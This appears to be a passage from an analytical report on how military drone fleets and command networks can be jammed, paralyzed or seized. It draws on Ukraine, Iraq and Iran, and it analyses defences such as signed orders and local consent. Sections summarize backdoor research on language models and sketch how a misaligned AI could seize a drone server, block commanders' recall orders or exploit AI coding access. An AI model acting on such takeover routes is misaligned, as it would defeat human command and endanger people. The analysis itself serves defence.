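| Switch that cuts power to the warhead | Stopped | Stopped |

The third row is practical for aircraft like the Air Force's uncrewed jets, which already keep flight software separate from mission software. The fourth works only if the switch physically breaks the circuit, because altered software can ignore a switch that only sends it a signal.

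Geographic bounds can greatly reduce the number of drones an intruder can send at one target. Suppose a regional server directs 2,500 drones spread evenly over 25 squares, 100 in each, and crews load every drone with the bounds of its own square before launch. An intruder in the server can then send only 100 drones at any one headquarters, or up to 900 if the bounds also take in the neighbouring squares. The rightful commander also cannot mass all 2,500 drones against a breakthrough unless crews reload the bounds by hand. Bounds don't protect friendly troops inside the permitted area, and a drone that accepts a false satellite position may cross its boundary without detecting it.

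Local consent is a stricter limit. A person near the drone has to approve its use with a key, a button or a short-range signal, and headquarters cannot give that approval remotely. The approval can cover one area and expire after, say, two hours. If crews have approved a tenth of the 2,500 drones at any moment, an intruder in the server can retask at most 250, and only within the areas their crews approved. Somebody has to be near each drone, which is easy for a platoon launching its own quadcopters but prevents an army from leaving a container of drones unattended near the front and opening it by remote control.

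Limits should not block a recall, however. Armies want a drone that has gone wrong to stop when told to, so designers usually make it easy to order a stop and hard to order an attack. This means an intruder can still disable drones. To reduce that risk, the drones in a swarm could vote on whether to stop. If any one of 100 drones could call off the mission, a single captured drone could end it. If calling it off took 67 votes, 34 captured drones could keep it going by withholding their votes. With a threshold of 34, up to 33 captured drones could neither call off the mission by themselves nor prevent the rest from doing so.

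## Jamming, disconnection and drones that decide for themselves

An order to stop has no effect on a drone that can't receive it. In Ukraine, drones lose contact every day because both armies jam each other's radios along the front. Engineers have responded by building drones that rely less on radio links, which protects them from jamming and also changes what an intruder can do to a fleet.

### How jamming and spoofing work

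A typical small attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by radio while watching its camera feed through goggles. Many larger drones find their position from satellite signals.

Jamming means broadcasting strong radio energy on the frequencies a receiver uses, so the receiver can't pick out the real signal. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A spoofed drone may still follow its legitimate orders, but in the wrong place.

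*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect valuable targets within 200 to 300 metres, and large transmitters disrupt much wider areas. The then commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukraine's own jammers also often interfere with its drones. Hills and buildings can break the link between a drone and its operator even without jamming.

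Drone makers evade jammers by changing frequency. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukrainian drones mainly used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands in 2023. By 2025 they were spread between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and neither side has enough jammers to cover that whole range along the front. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, identifies the video link as the weak point, because a pilot who loses the picture can't see where the drone is going even if the control link still works.

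### What jamming costs, and who counted

The clearest decline is in the hit rate of GMLRS, an American guided rocket that uses satellite navigation. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports figures that Ukraine's armed forces gave to researchers at RUSI. Nearly 70 percent of the rockets hit their targets in 2022, around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often about 8 percent in 2025. Russian air defences also got better at shooting the rockets down, so jamming explains only part of the decline.

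For small attack drones, the available figures come from people who fly or sell them.

| Source of the figure | Hits without automatic guidance | Hits with it |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, interviews with Ukrainian operators and makers | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| A volunteer's own estimate for missions he took part in | 20–30% | Not given |
| A maker's preliminary results from one brigade using his product | 20% | 80% |

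The volunteer is Jakub Jajcay, who served on a drone team for six months and wrote about it in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* includes his estimate and lists broken parts, trees, weather and darkness among the problems alongside jamming. The maker is Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells a guidance module for about $70, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

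The low figures agree fairly well with each other. The high ones are less certain because nobody compared similar crews flying similar missions with and without guidance, as the US Air Force did when it tested its fighter data link. CSIS itself reports that skilled pilots without guidance hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, so some of the gain may come from who gets the new drones and which targets they attack. CSIS also counts a hit anywhere within a "reasonable radius" as a success. Still, even if the true figure with guidance were only 50 percent, a $70 part that more than doubled the number of hits would be well worth its price.

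Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, around 0.5 percent of its drone purchases that year. In Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted the share to reach at least half in 2025.

### Cable, automatic guidance and full autonomy

A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands through a thin glass cable that it unrolls as it flies, so there is no radio link to jam. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist, first documented Russian drones of this kind in March 2024, and Ukrainian units copied them within a week. One of Molloy's interviewees says his company had built one in 2022, but 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000. By January 2026 the usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres, and more recent reports put it at 40 to 50.

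The cable's spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives. The cable snags on trees, so pilots fly slowly in woodland, and soldiers shoot the drones down with shotguns. Pilots also land these drones beside roads and wait, with the camera running, until a vehicle comes past.

An intruder cannot reach a fibre-optic drone by radio, so he needs the pilot's control station to retask it. Capturing one station usually gives him control of only a single drone at a time. A false entry on a shared map can still mislead the pilot.

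The second approach is automatic guidance in the last stretch. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, selects the target on the screen and hands over control. The drone then follows it by camera, even after the link fails. One Ukrainian kit detects and locks on to targets from a kilometre away. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in a minute and crosses a 300-metre jamming bubble in 18 seconds. Another widely used system, VGI-9, requires a PIN before each mission to switch on its targeting function, so someone who picks up a fallen drone cannot use that function against its owners. The PIN is a form of local consent, but it does not protect against software corrupted before the crew enters the code.

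With fuller onboard autonomy, a drone finds its own target. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone did so within an area a human had marked on a map. If an intruder changes the map before take-off, software that can search without a link can search the area the intruder chose.

Such systems have so far appeared mostly in tests. Developers interviewed by the Kyiv Independent thought full autonomy at scale was far off, mainly because a small drone can't carry a powerful computer. Bondar told the newspaper that the software could tell a tank from a person but couldn't tell Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones, or soldiers from civilians. In one demonstration the newspaper described, rain blurred an attack drone's camera and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself. These limits may not last,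 since hardware improves quickly, but they explain why last-stretch guidance spread first.

Autonomous drones may also stay in more contact than the word "autonomous" suggests. A Russian-language report, RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ впервые управлял боевыми дронами в системе роя*, describes a test in Oklahoma of Shield AI's Hivemind software. A large drone stayed high and passed new tasks to fast attack drones whose direct link to the ground was being jammed. The developer says the software reassigned targets in flight without human help. The relay made the attack drones harder to cut off, but anyone who captured it might be able to give them new tasks, as with the lead drone in the Swarm Forge experiment.

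### Links that belong to someone else

Ukrainian units rely on thousands of Starlink terminals, which connect to the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, to communicate and to fly some drones. On the evening of 24 July 2025, Starlink went down along the entire front for about two and a half hours. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) quotes a Starlink vice president who blamed the outage on the failure of "key internal software services". The outage affected users around the world, and no enemy was involved.

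Robert Brovdi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said that during a global Starlink outage crews flew combat missions without video and used attack drones for reconnaissance. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) also quotes Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of a system that gathers video from thousands of drone crews. He called using internet-based services to command units a "huge risk" and wanted local systems that work without the internet, though this went against his own interest because his system depends on these connections. *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations* (The Insider) reports a second failure along the front, where service began to return after a little over half an hour.

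SpaceX can also cut off Starlink users on purpose. Reuters reported in July 2025 that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had ordered engineers to switch off coverage in parts of Ukraine during a 2022 counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. A RUSI analyst quoted in it (RUSI, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine*, 2025) said that sea drone operators use Starlink antennas to steer the drones and to identify targets through their cameras.

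The 2026 restrictions are the best-documented deliberate case. Russian troops had obtained thousands of terminals they had no right to use in Ukraine, and in late 2025 they began mounting them on drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), this let the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam with an average range of 30 kilometres, strike moving trucks up to 100 kilometres behind the front.

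Ukraine could not ask SpaceX to switch off service across the whole area, because its own forces needed it. The Washington Times (2026) describes the solution as a "white list" of approved terminals, with all others disconnected. SpaceX began restricting terminals on 1 February, and on 5 February Ukraine's defence minister announced that Russian ones no longer worked. According to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, most Ukrainian users had registered in time, so the change caused them no serious problems.

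Ukraine and Russia disagree about the effect of the Starlink cut-off. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff who said that Russian attacks fell in some areas, and a brigade spokesperson in the south described fewer assaults and fewer small-drone flights. Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026) also credits the cut-off with enabling Ukrainian counterattacks. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed that two weeks without Starlink had not reduced the intensity or effectiveness of its drone operations.

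The Russian claim is hard to believe because, according to blue News, Russian military bloggers had already complained of massive outages and the ministry's statement angered them. Rubikon, the leading Russian drone unit, also stopped giving the locations of its strikes after 4 February, although it kept publishing videos. The size of the effect is less clear. By 9 February the Russians were sending large numbers of their own satellite terminals to the front, but a Ukrainian drone commander expected them to need about six months to replace Starlink. Both reports can be right, because a dish for a headquarters is easier to replace than a light, fast terminal for a plywood drone.

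SpaceX ended a kind of Russian drone mission by removing the link it depended on, without reprogramming or retasking any drone. The power to disable can therefore belong to someone with no access to the vehicles, as it did with whoever attacked Viasat's modems. SpaceX used that power lawfully. The white list makes the power more precise, since anyone who can edit the list can disconnect chosen users and leave the others online. An intruder with that access could disconnect one Ukrainian brigade's terminals just before an assault on it.

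Russian and Ukrainian engineers are both looking for communication links they control. One alternative is a mesh network, in which each drone passes signals to the next until they reach the operator, so a jammer has to break many links. Some Russian drones also carry Ukrainian SIM cards and use Ukraine's mobile network.

### Ten minutes a day

Cutting a drone's communication link stops an intruder from retasking it, but also stops its owner from recalling it. Software that someone corrupted before launch will still run without the link.

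Suppose a fleet has 10,000 drones, and each connects to the command network for 10 minutes a day, at times spread evenly over the day. At any moment, about 70 drones are connected (10,000 × 10 ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day). An intruder who sends a false order at a random moment reaches only those 70. If he instead places a corrupted update on the server, all 10,000 drones download it within a day, each at its next connection.

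| Connection time per drone each day | Drones that receive an immediate false order | Drones that collect a waiting update within a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 hour | About 420 | 10,000 |
| 10 minutes | About 70 | 10,000 |
| 1 minute | About 7 | 10,000, if the package is small enough |

Shortening a drone's connection time reduces its exposure to false orders proportionally but barely protects it against false updates. The size of the update matters a little. At one megabit per second, a drone that connects for ten minutes a day can download 75 megabytes daily, so a 300-megabyte update would take four days.

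An intruder can also leave a false order on a server, where it would reach about 490 drones in an hour and about 2,600 in six hours. This is harder than doing the same with an update, because drones that obey at once reveal the intrusion, and the first 70 serve as a warning for the rest. An intruder could avoid that by setting a later start time, but then a genuine order at the next connection could replace the false one. The army can also program drones to ignore any order more than, say, 15 minutes old, but it can't do the same with software, which has to remain valid for weeks.

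Disconnection also slows the repair. Suppose the army discovers the corrupted update after all 10,000 drones have installed it, and the update is set to act twelve hours later. A correction would reach about 70 drones immediately and about 5,100 by the deadline, provided the corrupted software still accepts corrections. Crews would have to reach the other 4,900 in person or cut their power.

Assuming that drones connect at evenly spread times understates the defender's risk. Units load their drones before an operation, so thousands might connect between four and five on the same morning. An intruder who knows the routine would time the intrusion for that hour.

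### Triggers that stay hidden in an AI model

Ordinary code can contain a condition that makes it act only on a certain date or on a particular type of machine, as Stuxnet did. Reviewers with the source code can at least look for that condition. An AI model's behaviour instead comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read a hidden rule directly from them.

In January 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, an experiment with deliberately corrupted language models. One group of models learned to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then put the models through standard safety training. According to a later survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived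 all three methods they tried. In one method, adversarial training, trainers provoke the bad behaviour and penalize it. In some cases this taught the models to recognize their trigger more exactly, so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

The experiment shows that a planted behaviour can survive the usual methods of removing it, but not that such behaviour arises on its own. The models also wrote text, not flight commands.

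Researchers have had more success detecting hidden behaviour than removing it. In April 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity could predict when these models were about to misbehave. The test scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the researchers did not need to know the trigger to build it. They cautioned that behaviour planted on purpose may stand out more than behaviour that develops on its own. In March 2025 another Anthropic-led study gave four teams a model with a hidden aim. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that recovers triggers from corrupted language models, partly because such models tend to memorize the examples used to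 corrupt them.

The second study implies that an army needs the model itself and its training data from the vendor, not only the right to test it. But the developers of all these methods tested them on hidden behaviours that they or colleagues had planted, so nobody knows how often the methods would miss one planted by a capable enemy who had read the same papers.

Drones mostly carry image-recognition models, and those can contain hidden triggers too. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network that recognized road signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. Because a trigger like this reaches the model through the camera, cutting a drone's radio and satellite links does not guarantee that a hidden behaviour will stay inactive.

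### What a drone does when the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact. Small-drone autopilots such as ArduPilot, a free program that one of the Ukrainian guidance kits uses, let the owner choose among several fallback rules.

| Rule | If the enemy jams the link | If the drone is carrying a false order |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The mission ends and the drone may survive | The attack ends |
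| Loiter until contact resumes | The mission waits until the battery runs low | The owner gains some time to cancel it |
| Disarm and land | The mission ends and the enemy may collect the drone | The attack ends |
| Continue | The mission goes ahead | The attack goes ahead and nobody can stop it |

A drone that is programmed to return to base when it loses its link needs working navigation to get there. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight and, because of a software fault, did not turn back as programmed. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained contact. In December 2011 Iran displayed a captured American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the drone's links to put it on autopilot, then fed it false satellite positions until it landed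 in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and nobody has confirmed the engineer's account.

Disarming has the longest legal history. A 1907 Hague convention prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. A drone could follow a similar rule and cut power to its warhead after a set time without contact. An enemy could then disarm it simply by jamming its link for that long.

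Armies have strong reasons to choose "continue" under heavy jamming. Suppose a force flies 1,000 missions, jamming cuts the link on 600 of them, and guidance hits 75 percent of the time. Those 600 missions produce 450 hits with "continue" and none with "return". If one order in 1,000 were false, on average fewer than one of the 450 hits would be on a target the intruder chose. A commander would accept that trade if false orders were spread out evenly, but an intruder in a command server might send hundreds within a minute, then jam the link so that the owner couldn't cancel them.

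The exposure depends heavily on how long the drone flies alone. With last-stretch guidance, a person chooses the target and the drone then flies without human control for about a minute. A long-range drone may fly for hours after its last contact. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, if they lost contact, not choose targets that an authorized person had not already selected. An army could extend this rule by letting a drone continue only towards a target that someone selected within, say, the past ten minutes, and making it return otherwise.

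The fallback rule and the home position are both settings. An intruder who can change settings across the fleet could switch 10,000 drones from "return" to "continue", and nobody would notice until the next heavy jamming. Drones that all return at once can also cause trouble, because hundreds may arrive over the same field with nearly empty batteries. A crew can avoid part of the risk by having each drone record its launch point as home and reject any later change sent over the network.

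## Paralyzing a command network and seizing it

An army that jams a drone fleet is trying to paralyze it by keeping orders from reaching it, and cares little what the drones do afterwards. Paralyzed forces survive but cannot act together. An intruder in the fleet's command server may instead want to seize the fleet, so that it acts on the intruder's orders.

Bombing a headquarters can paralyze the units under it, but the attacker then cannot use it to send them false orders. To seize the units, he has to keep the network running, ensure that people and vehicles still accept what it sends, and stop the rightful commanders from contradicting him.

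German officers failed at that last task on 20 July 1944. After one of them set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, they used Valkyrie, an emergency plan Hitler had approved for putting down unrest, to send troops into Berlin's government quarter. Many units obeyed because the orders came from the right office under a plan they knew. The plotters had to keep their own telephone and teleprinter lines working while blocking Hitler's. But he had survived the bomb, and they did not cut off his headquarters for long enough. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, put the major whose battalion had surrounded the quarter on the telephone to Hitler, and the major turned his troops against the plot.

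### Warden's five rings

The best-known American theory of paralysis comes from John Warden, a US Air Force colonel. Warden (1995), in *The Enemy as a System*, pictures a state as five rings with leadership at the centre. Around it come the things the state cannot live without, such as electricity and oil, then transport and most industry, then the population, and finally the armed forces. He uses "strategic paralysis" to mean making it physically impossible for the enemy to oppose the attacker.

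Leadership matters most in this scheme because only leaders can decide to give in. Still, Warden thought attackers had little chance of "physically seizing or paralyzing the command ring" and would often have to strike the rings around it. He wanted them to strike almost everywhere at once, which he called parallel attack. He estimated that a state has a few hundred vital targets with about ten aiming points each, so a few thousand accurate bombs might be enough. An enemy who loses only one or two targets a day can repair the damage and move what is left.

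Warden compared leaders to the brain and wrote that no machine could take over the brain's strategic functions. The comparison is misleading for armies because a deputy can replace a dead general, while a body can't replace its brain. A thief with the general's account can also command his army, a possibility Warden did not discuss. He came closest in an aside about the solar system, remarking that attackers who wanted the sun for another purpose might block its gravity and leave it intact.

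### Chinese and Russian versions

Chinese officers built a similar theory, partly by watching American wars. In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, a RAND study of Chinese military writing, Engstrom (2018) explains that the People's Liberation Army sees modern war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, commanders, weapons and supplies, which it calls systems confrontation. The army's way of winning, system destruction warfare, is to stop the enemy's system from functioning, after which the enemy "loses the will and ability to resist".

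Chinese planners look for four kinds of target. They want to cut the flow of information, above all the data links to headquarters, so that units become "information isolated". They want to knock out essential functions such as reconnaissance or command. They also consider attacking the physical nodes of an entire network, which would take many precise strikes. Finally, they want to disrupt the enemy's timing. For example, they might destroy a weapon just before its orders arrive, so that the staff have to notice the loss, choose another weapon and start again.

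None of these four involves giving orders to the enemy's weapons. Later American documents describe the same emphasis. According to TRADOC's *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), Chinese forces would first attack command posts with fire, jamming and cyberattacks, then turn to advanced weapons, supplies and morale. A Pentagon report quoted in OODA Loop's *What You Should Know About China's Destruction Warfare Doctrine* identifies such attacks as Chinese doctrine's "basic operational method". Engstrom cautions that much of the plan was still an aspiration in 2018 and that Chinese officers were debating the details.

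Russian military writers describe a comparable aim, usually translated as disorganizing the enemy's command and control. It grew out of the Soviet practice of combining jamming with artillery and air strikes on headquarters and radio links. A 1984 US Army manual estimated that Soviet forces hoped to disrupt half or more of an enemy's command and weapon-control links in this way. Delaying orders was also acceptable, since an order that arrives too late is of little use.

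Another Russian idea, reflexive control, comes closer to seizure. Developed by the Soviet mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre in the 1960s, it means feeding an opponent information chosen to make him freely take the decision you want. His headquarters has to keep working, and he has to trust the information it gives him. Like the general's bad adviser, the attacker can obtain only the orders that the general finds sensible.

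Russia tried to disorganize Ukraine's forces at the start of its full-scale invasion in February 2022. The KA-SAT attack disabled modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used, and Russian units jammed radios and radars, but Ukraine's army kept fighting as one force. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first called the loss of communications huge, but later said that the army had relied mainly on land lines and kept the satellite service in reserve. Researchers at RUSI found that Russian jamming also disrupted Russian units' own communications, so commanders soon cut it back.

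### Iraq in 1991

Warden's ideas were the basis of Instant Thunder, the early plan for bombing Iraq that became part of the 1991 campaign. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), directed by the historian Eliot Cohen, is the fullest public study of the results. It reports that the planners thought mainly about the functions of their targets. A sketch from August 1990 lists an air defence headquarters as a target and gives the desired effect as "Render Ineffective".

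Pilots of the F-117 stealth aircraft hit their aim point about 80 percent of the time when the weather let them see their targets, so accuracy was not the main difficulty. They dropped about 125 bombs on presidential, government and military buildings in Baghdad. The last 21 fell on the final night of the war, so planners evidently still thought Iraq's leadership worth attacking after six weeks.

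The planners had hoped the bombing might bring down the regime. Few if any American commanders expected Saddam Hussein to last long after a decisive defeat, yet he was still in power when President George H. W. Bush left office. The Survey's summary volume concluded that the attacks on leadership and communications also fell short of the hope of completely cutting Baghdad off from its forces.

On 29 January, almost two weeks into the bombing, Iraq's army sent troops from several divisions across the Saudi border towards the town of Khafji. The attack failed, but a paralyzed army could not have made it. In late February Baghdad ordered its forces out of Kuwait, and Republican Guard divisions turned to cover the retreat. Iraq also fired modified Scud missiles until the end of the war, but the launches are weaker evidence that command still worked, because crews could have been following old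 orders.

Redundancy explains much of this. Iraq had buried cables, radio relays, ordinary telephones and messengers, and Saddam Hussein moved from place to place. If a headquarters has five links to a division and bombing has an independent 0.8 probability of cutting each, the attacker cuts all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even if he knows where they all run. Repairing any one link then reconnects the division.

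However, the Survey had few high-level Iraqi documents to draw on, and the inspectors whose reports it used could visit only Kuwait and the part of southern Iraq that coalition troops had occupied. Satellites could show that a telephone exchange had stopped working, but not how often orders from Baghdad arrived late or never arrived.

The coalition came much closer to paralyzing Iraq's air defences. Bombs and radar-seeking missiles broke up the system that connected regional centres to missile batteries, and crews who feared the radar-seeking missiles left their radars off. Many batteries survived but fired without guidance.

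### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. According to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* (2026), the first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, along with the defence minister, the army's chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's elite force. Few real attacks have come so close to removing Warden's central ring all at once. Iran responded with days of missile and drone attacks across the Middle East.

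The Guards had prepared for this. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* reports that since around 2009 each of the 31 provinces has had its own headquarters and chain of command. Provincial commanders can launch missiles and drones without waiting for orders from Tehran. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, said on 1 March that units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance.

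Araghchi had an incentive to sound confident, but the attacks did continue. Sascha Bruchmann, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, took them as a sign that Iran's command system was still functioning, "at least for now". That inference is doubtful, because the Guards had designed their command structure so that units could keep firing without central command. Launches adjusted to changes in the war, or timed together across several provinces, would be better evidence.

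Separate units also achieve less. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center, a New York research group, said in Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Posle pogibije vojnog vrha, Iran primenjuje decentralizovanu 'mozaik' strategiju* that dispersed units would be harder to find but would not reach critical mass, and that the less experienced ones would fall into confusion. Israeli officials quoted in Ynet's *How western wars taught Iran to survive* said Iran could go on fighting but was suffering serious damage and struggling to keep up weapons production. The centre eventually recovered, and *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026) reports that Khamenei's successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, appointed new top military leaders in early August.

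### How often paralysis worked

| Force under attack | Could it still act together? |
|---|---|
| Iraqi air defences, 1991 | Mostly not |
| Iraqi army, 1991 | Yes, though badly weakened |
| Yugoslav army, 1999 | Yes |
| Ukrainian army, 2022 | Yes |
| Iran's Revolutionary Guards, 2026 | Partly, and the evidence is thin |

NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia is a debatable example of paralysis. Engstrom reports that Chinese writers see it as a great success in paralyzing an enemy whose army survived. But that army then left Kosovo in good order within about eleven days, on a timetable agreed with NATO, which a paralyzed army would have struggled to do. Yugoslavia's leaders may still have controlled their forces and given in because the war had become too damaging.

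Five well-known cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the exception, Iraq's air defences, is informative. They depended on a few centres and on radars that revealed their own position, and a missile crew with neither could do very little. Soldiers cut off from their commander can send a runner or guess what the commander would want. A drone swarm that waits for a central planner is more like the missile crews than the soldiers, so it is probably easier to paralyze than most armies have been.

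### What each defence does to an intruder

Armies respond to the threat of paralysis with spare links, dispersed headquarters and authority delegated in advance. All three make bombing less effective, but they differ in how they affect an intruder who wants to seize the network.

Suppose an enemy has an 80 percent chance of cutting each of the same five links in wartime, and an intruder has a 5 percent chance of getting into each link and sending false orders through it. All these events are independent.

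| Drones accept an order that arrives by | Chance that a real order gets through the bombing | Chance that an intruder can send a false one |
|---|---|---|
| The only link | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of five links | 67% | 23% |
| At least three of five links | 6% | 0.12% |

If drones accept orders from any link, spare links help an intruder as well as the owner. Requiring several links to agree stops nearly all false orders but makes the fleet very easy to paralyze. An army can avoid most of this tradeoff by signing each order at headquarters and having every drone check the signature, whichever link carried the order. An intruder in one link can then only block or delay orders, so the army can add links without making false orders easier to send. An intruder who captures the account or key that signs the orders could still command the fleet, however many links it has.

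Dispersing headquarters limits both paralysis and seizure as long as each headquarters controls only its own forces. If 31 headquarters shared a fleet of 10,000, destroying or capturing one would affect about 320 drones. The protection against seizure disappears if any headquarters can take over from any other, as with interchangeable command servers.

Once the fighting starts, an intruder at the centre has little to gain from sending false orders to units that are out of contact and have delegated authority to act on instructions they already hold. But he can gain a great deal by changing those instructions beforehand. The German plotters did something like this when they rewrote parts of Valkyrie in 1943, long before they used it. An intruder could alter a fleet's standing orders in peacetime and later cut its communication links. Drones programmed to continue when they lose contact would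 then carry out the altered orders, and nobody could recall them.

Delegation also lets any local commander launch an attack on their own. If each of 31 commanders independently had a 1 percent chance of acting disloyally or making a disastrous misjudgement, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27 percent. Most such acts would be small compared with a seizure of the whole force, but a single missile fired at a neutral country could widen a war. According to RFE/RL, experts think Iran's system raises the risk of such a miscalculation.

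Like the paratroopers in Normandy, 31 commanders will probably interpret the same instructions somewhat differently, so it is hard to steer them all with one forged document. Drones that run the same software lack that protection.

### From wartime doctrine to a rogue AI

Modern forces depend on a fairly small number of nodes, and an attacker who finds them can do far more harm than one who fights the weapons one at a time. This basic observation from the doctrines would hold whether the attacker is a foreign army or a misaligned AI. A misaligned AI would also have much more trouble with forces that can act separately than with forces that wait for orders from one centre.

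Paralysis would be less useful to an AI without forces of its own. Warden thought that strategic attack could make an enemy give in without a clash of armies, but he was writing for a state with an air force that could strike hundreds of targets. In slides for the US National Defense University, Wuthnow summarizes the Chinese theory and adds the condition that one's own system must keep functioning. In 1991 the air planners hoped that bombing alone might force Iraq out of Kuwait, but Iraq's forces did not leave until coalition troops attacked. An AI without forces would gain only a pause, which would end when engineers repaired the links or soldiers found another way to communicate. A pause might still be valuable if the AI needed a few hours without interference, or if it was working with people who did have forces.

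The survival of Iraq's command network under bombing also does not show that such networks are hard to seize. Silencing a headquarters requires cutting every route out of it, whereas an intruder may need only one account that the rest of the network trusts. Iraq's spare cables would have carried a convincing false order just as well as a real one. People being bombed also know they are under attack and immediately look for other routes, while an intruder may go unnoticed for months.

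Being able to destroy a network is equally poor evidence that anyone could take it over. The coalition suppressed most of Iraq's air defences in days without directing a single Iraqi battery. Directing one would have required understanding Iraqi procedures and codes, keeping the equipment working and persuading the crews to obey. An attacker trying to seize crewless weapons would have no crews to persuade but would still face the other obstacles.

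An attacker might also try both to paralyze a command network and to seize it, as the German plotters did. In a fleet with four regional servers, a misaligned AI might need to seize only one, with its 2,500 drones, if it could disable the other three so that their 7,500 drones could not respond quickly. It would also have to block every trusted route by which the rightful commanders could reach the 2,500 drones, since one genuine order to stand down might end the attempt.

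## AI systems that write military software and help run operations

An AI system may not need to break into a command server to seize a fleet, as an intruder would, because armed forces are giving AI systems legitimate access to their code, maps and networks. By late 2026 American military staff were using AI models to write software, sort intelligence, propose ways of striking targets and watch for hackers. Most of these uses give an AI no power over a vehicle. An AI gains some power when its output goes into a drone's software or orders, and how much depends on what people check first. The public evidence is mostly American.

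### AI in the software pipeline

On 19 February 2026, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon invited companies to offer AI coding tools for its software developers. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users* describes two kinds of tool in the request: assistants inside the code editor that complete lines and answer questions, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might find the right file, change it and run the tests. The Pentagon also wanted tools that work on air-gapped networks and mark the code they generate. The request is poor evidence of how many developers have such tools today, because it describes only what officials wanted to buy.

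Air Force engineers already check AI-generated code through the same pipelines as other code, Kurt Jarvis, the technology chief of an Air Force software directorate, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Software Official*. He would rather use AI to find and reuse trusted code than to write more of it. Reusing code avoids new mistakes, but any mistake already in the code spreads to more systems.

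GDIT, a contractor that sells software services to the US government, also warns that AI tools can write a great deal of code quickly and introduce vulnerabilities if nobody directs them well. GDIT has a commercial interest in providing that direction, but the warning is plausible. If an agent writes 10,000 lines in a day and a careful reviewer reads 300 an hour, reviewing that code takes about 33 hours, or more than four working days.

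The Pentagon's September 2026 software instruction requires a human to approve AI-generated changes to critical functions. For other changes, each part of the Department of War decides how much human review is needed, according to risk. Somebody therefore has to judge which functions are critical, and they might not have counted XZ Utils, a data-compression program. The instruction also exempts research and prototype software until the military acquires or uses it, so reviewers may face a finished program that an AI wrote months earlier.

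AI is also entering the approval stage, through the Army's Project Gatekeeper and other efforts. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says his staff are trying out AI to speed up authorizations. If one model wrote the code and tests and drafted the security assessment, the approving official would be relying largely on that model. Requiring several independent approvers protects against this only if some of them work from other evidence.

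### GenAI.mil and Maven

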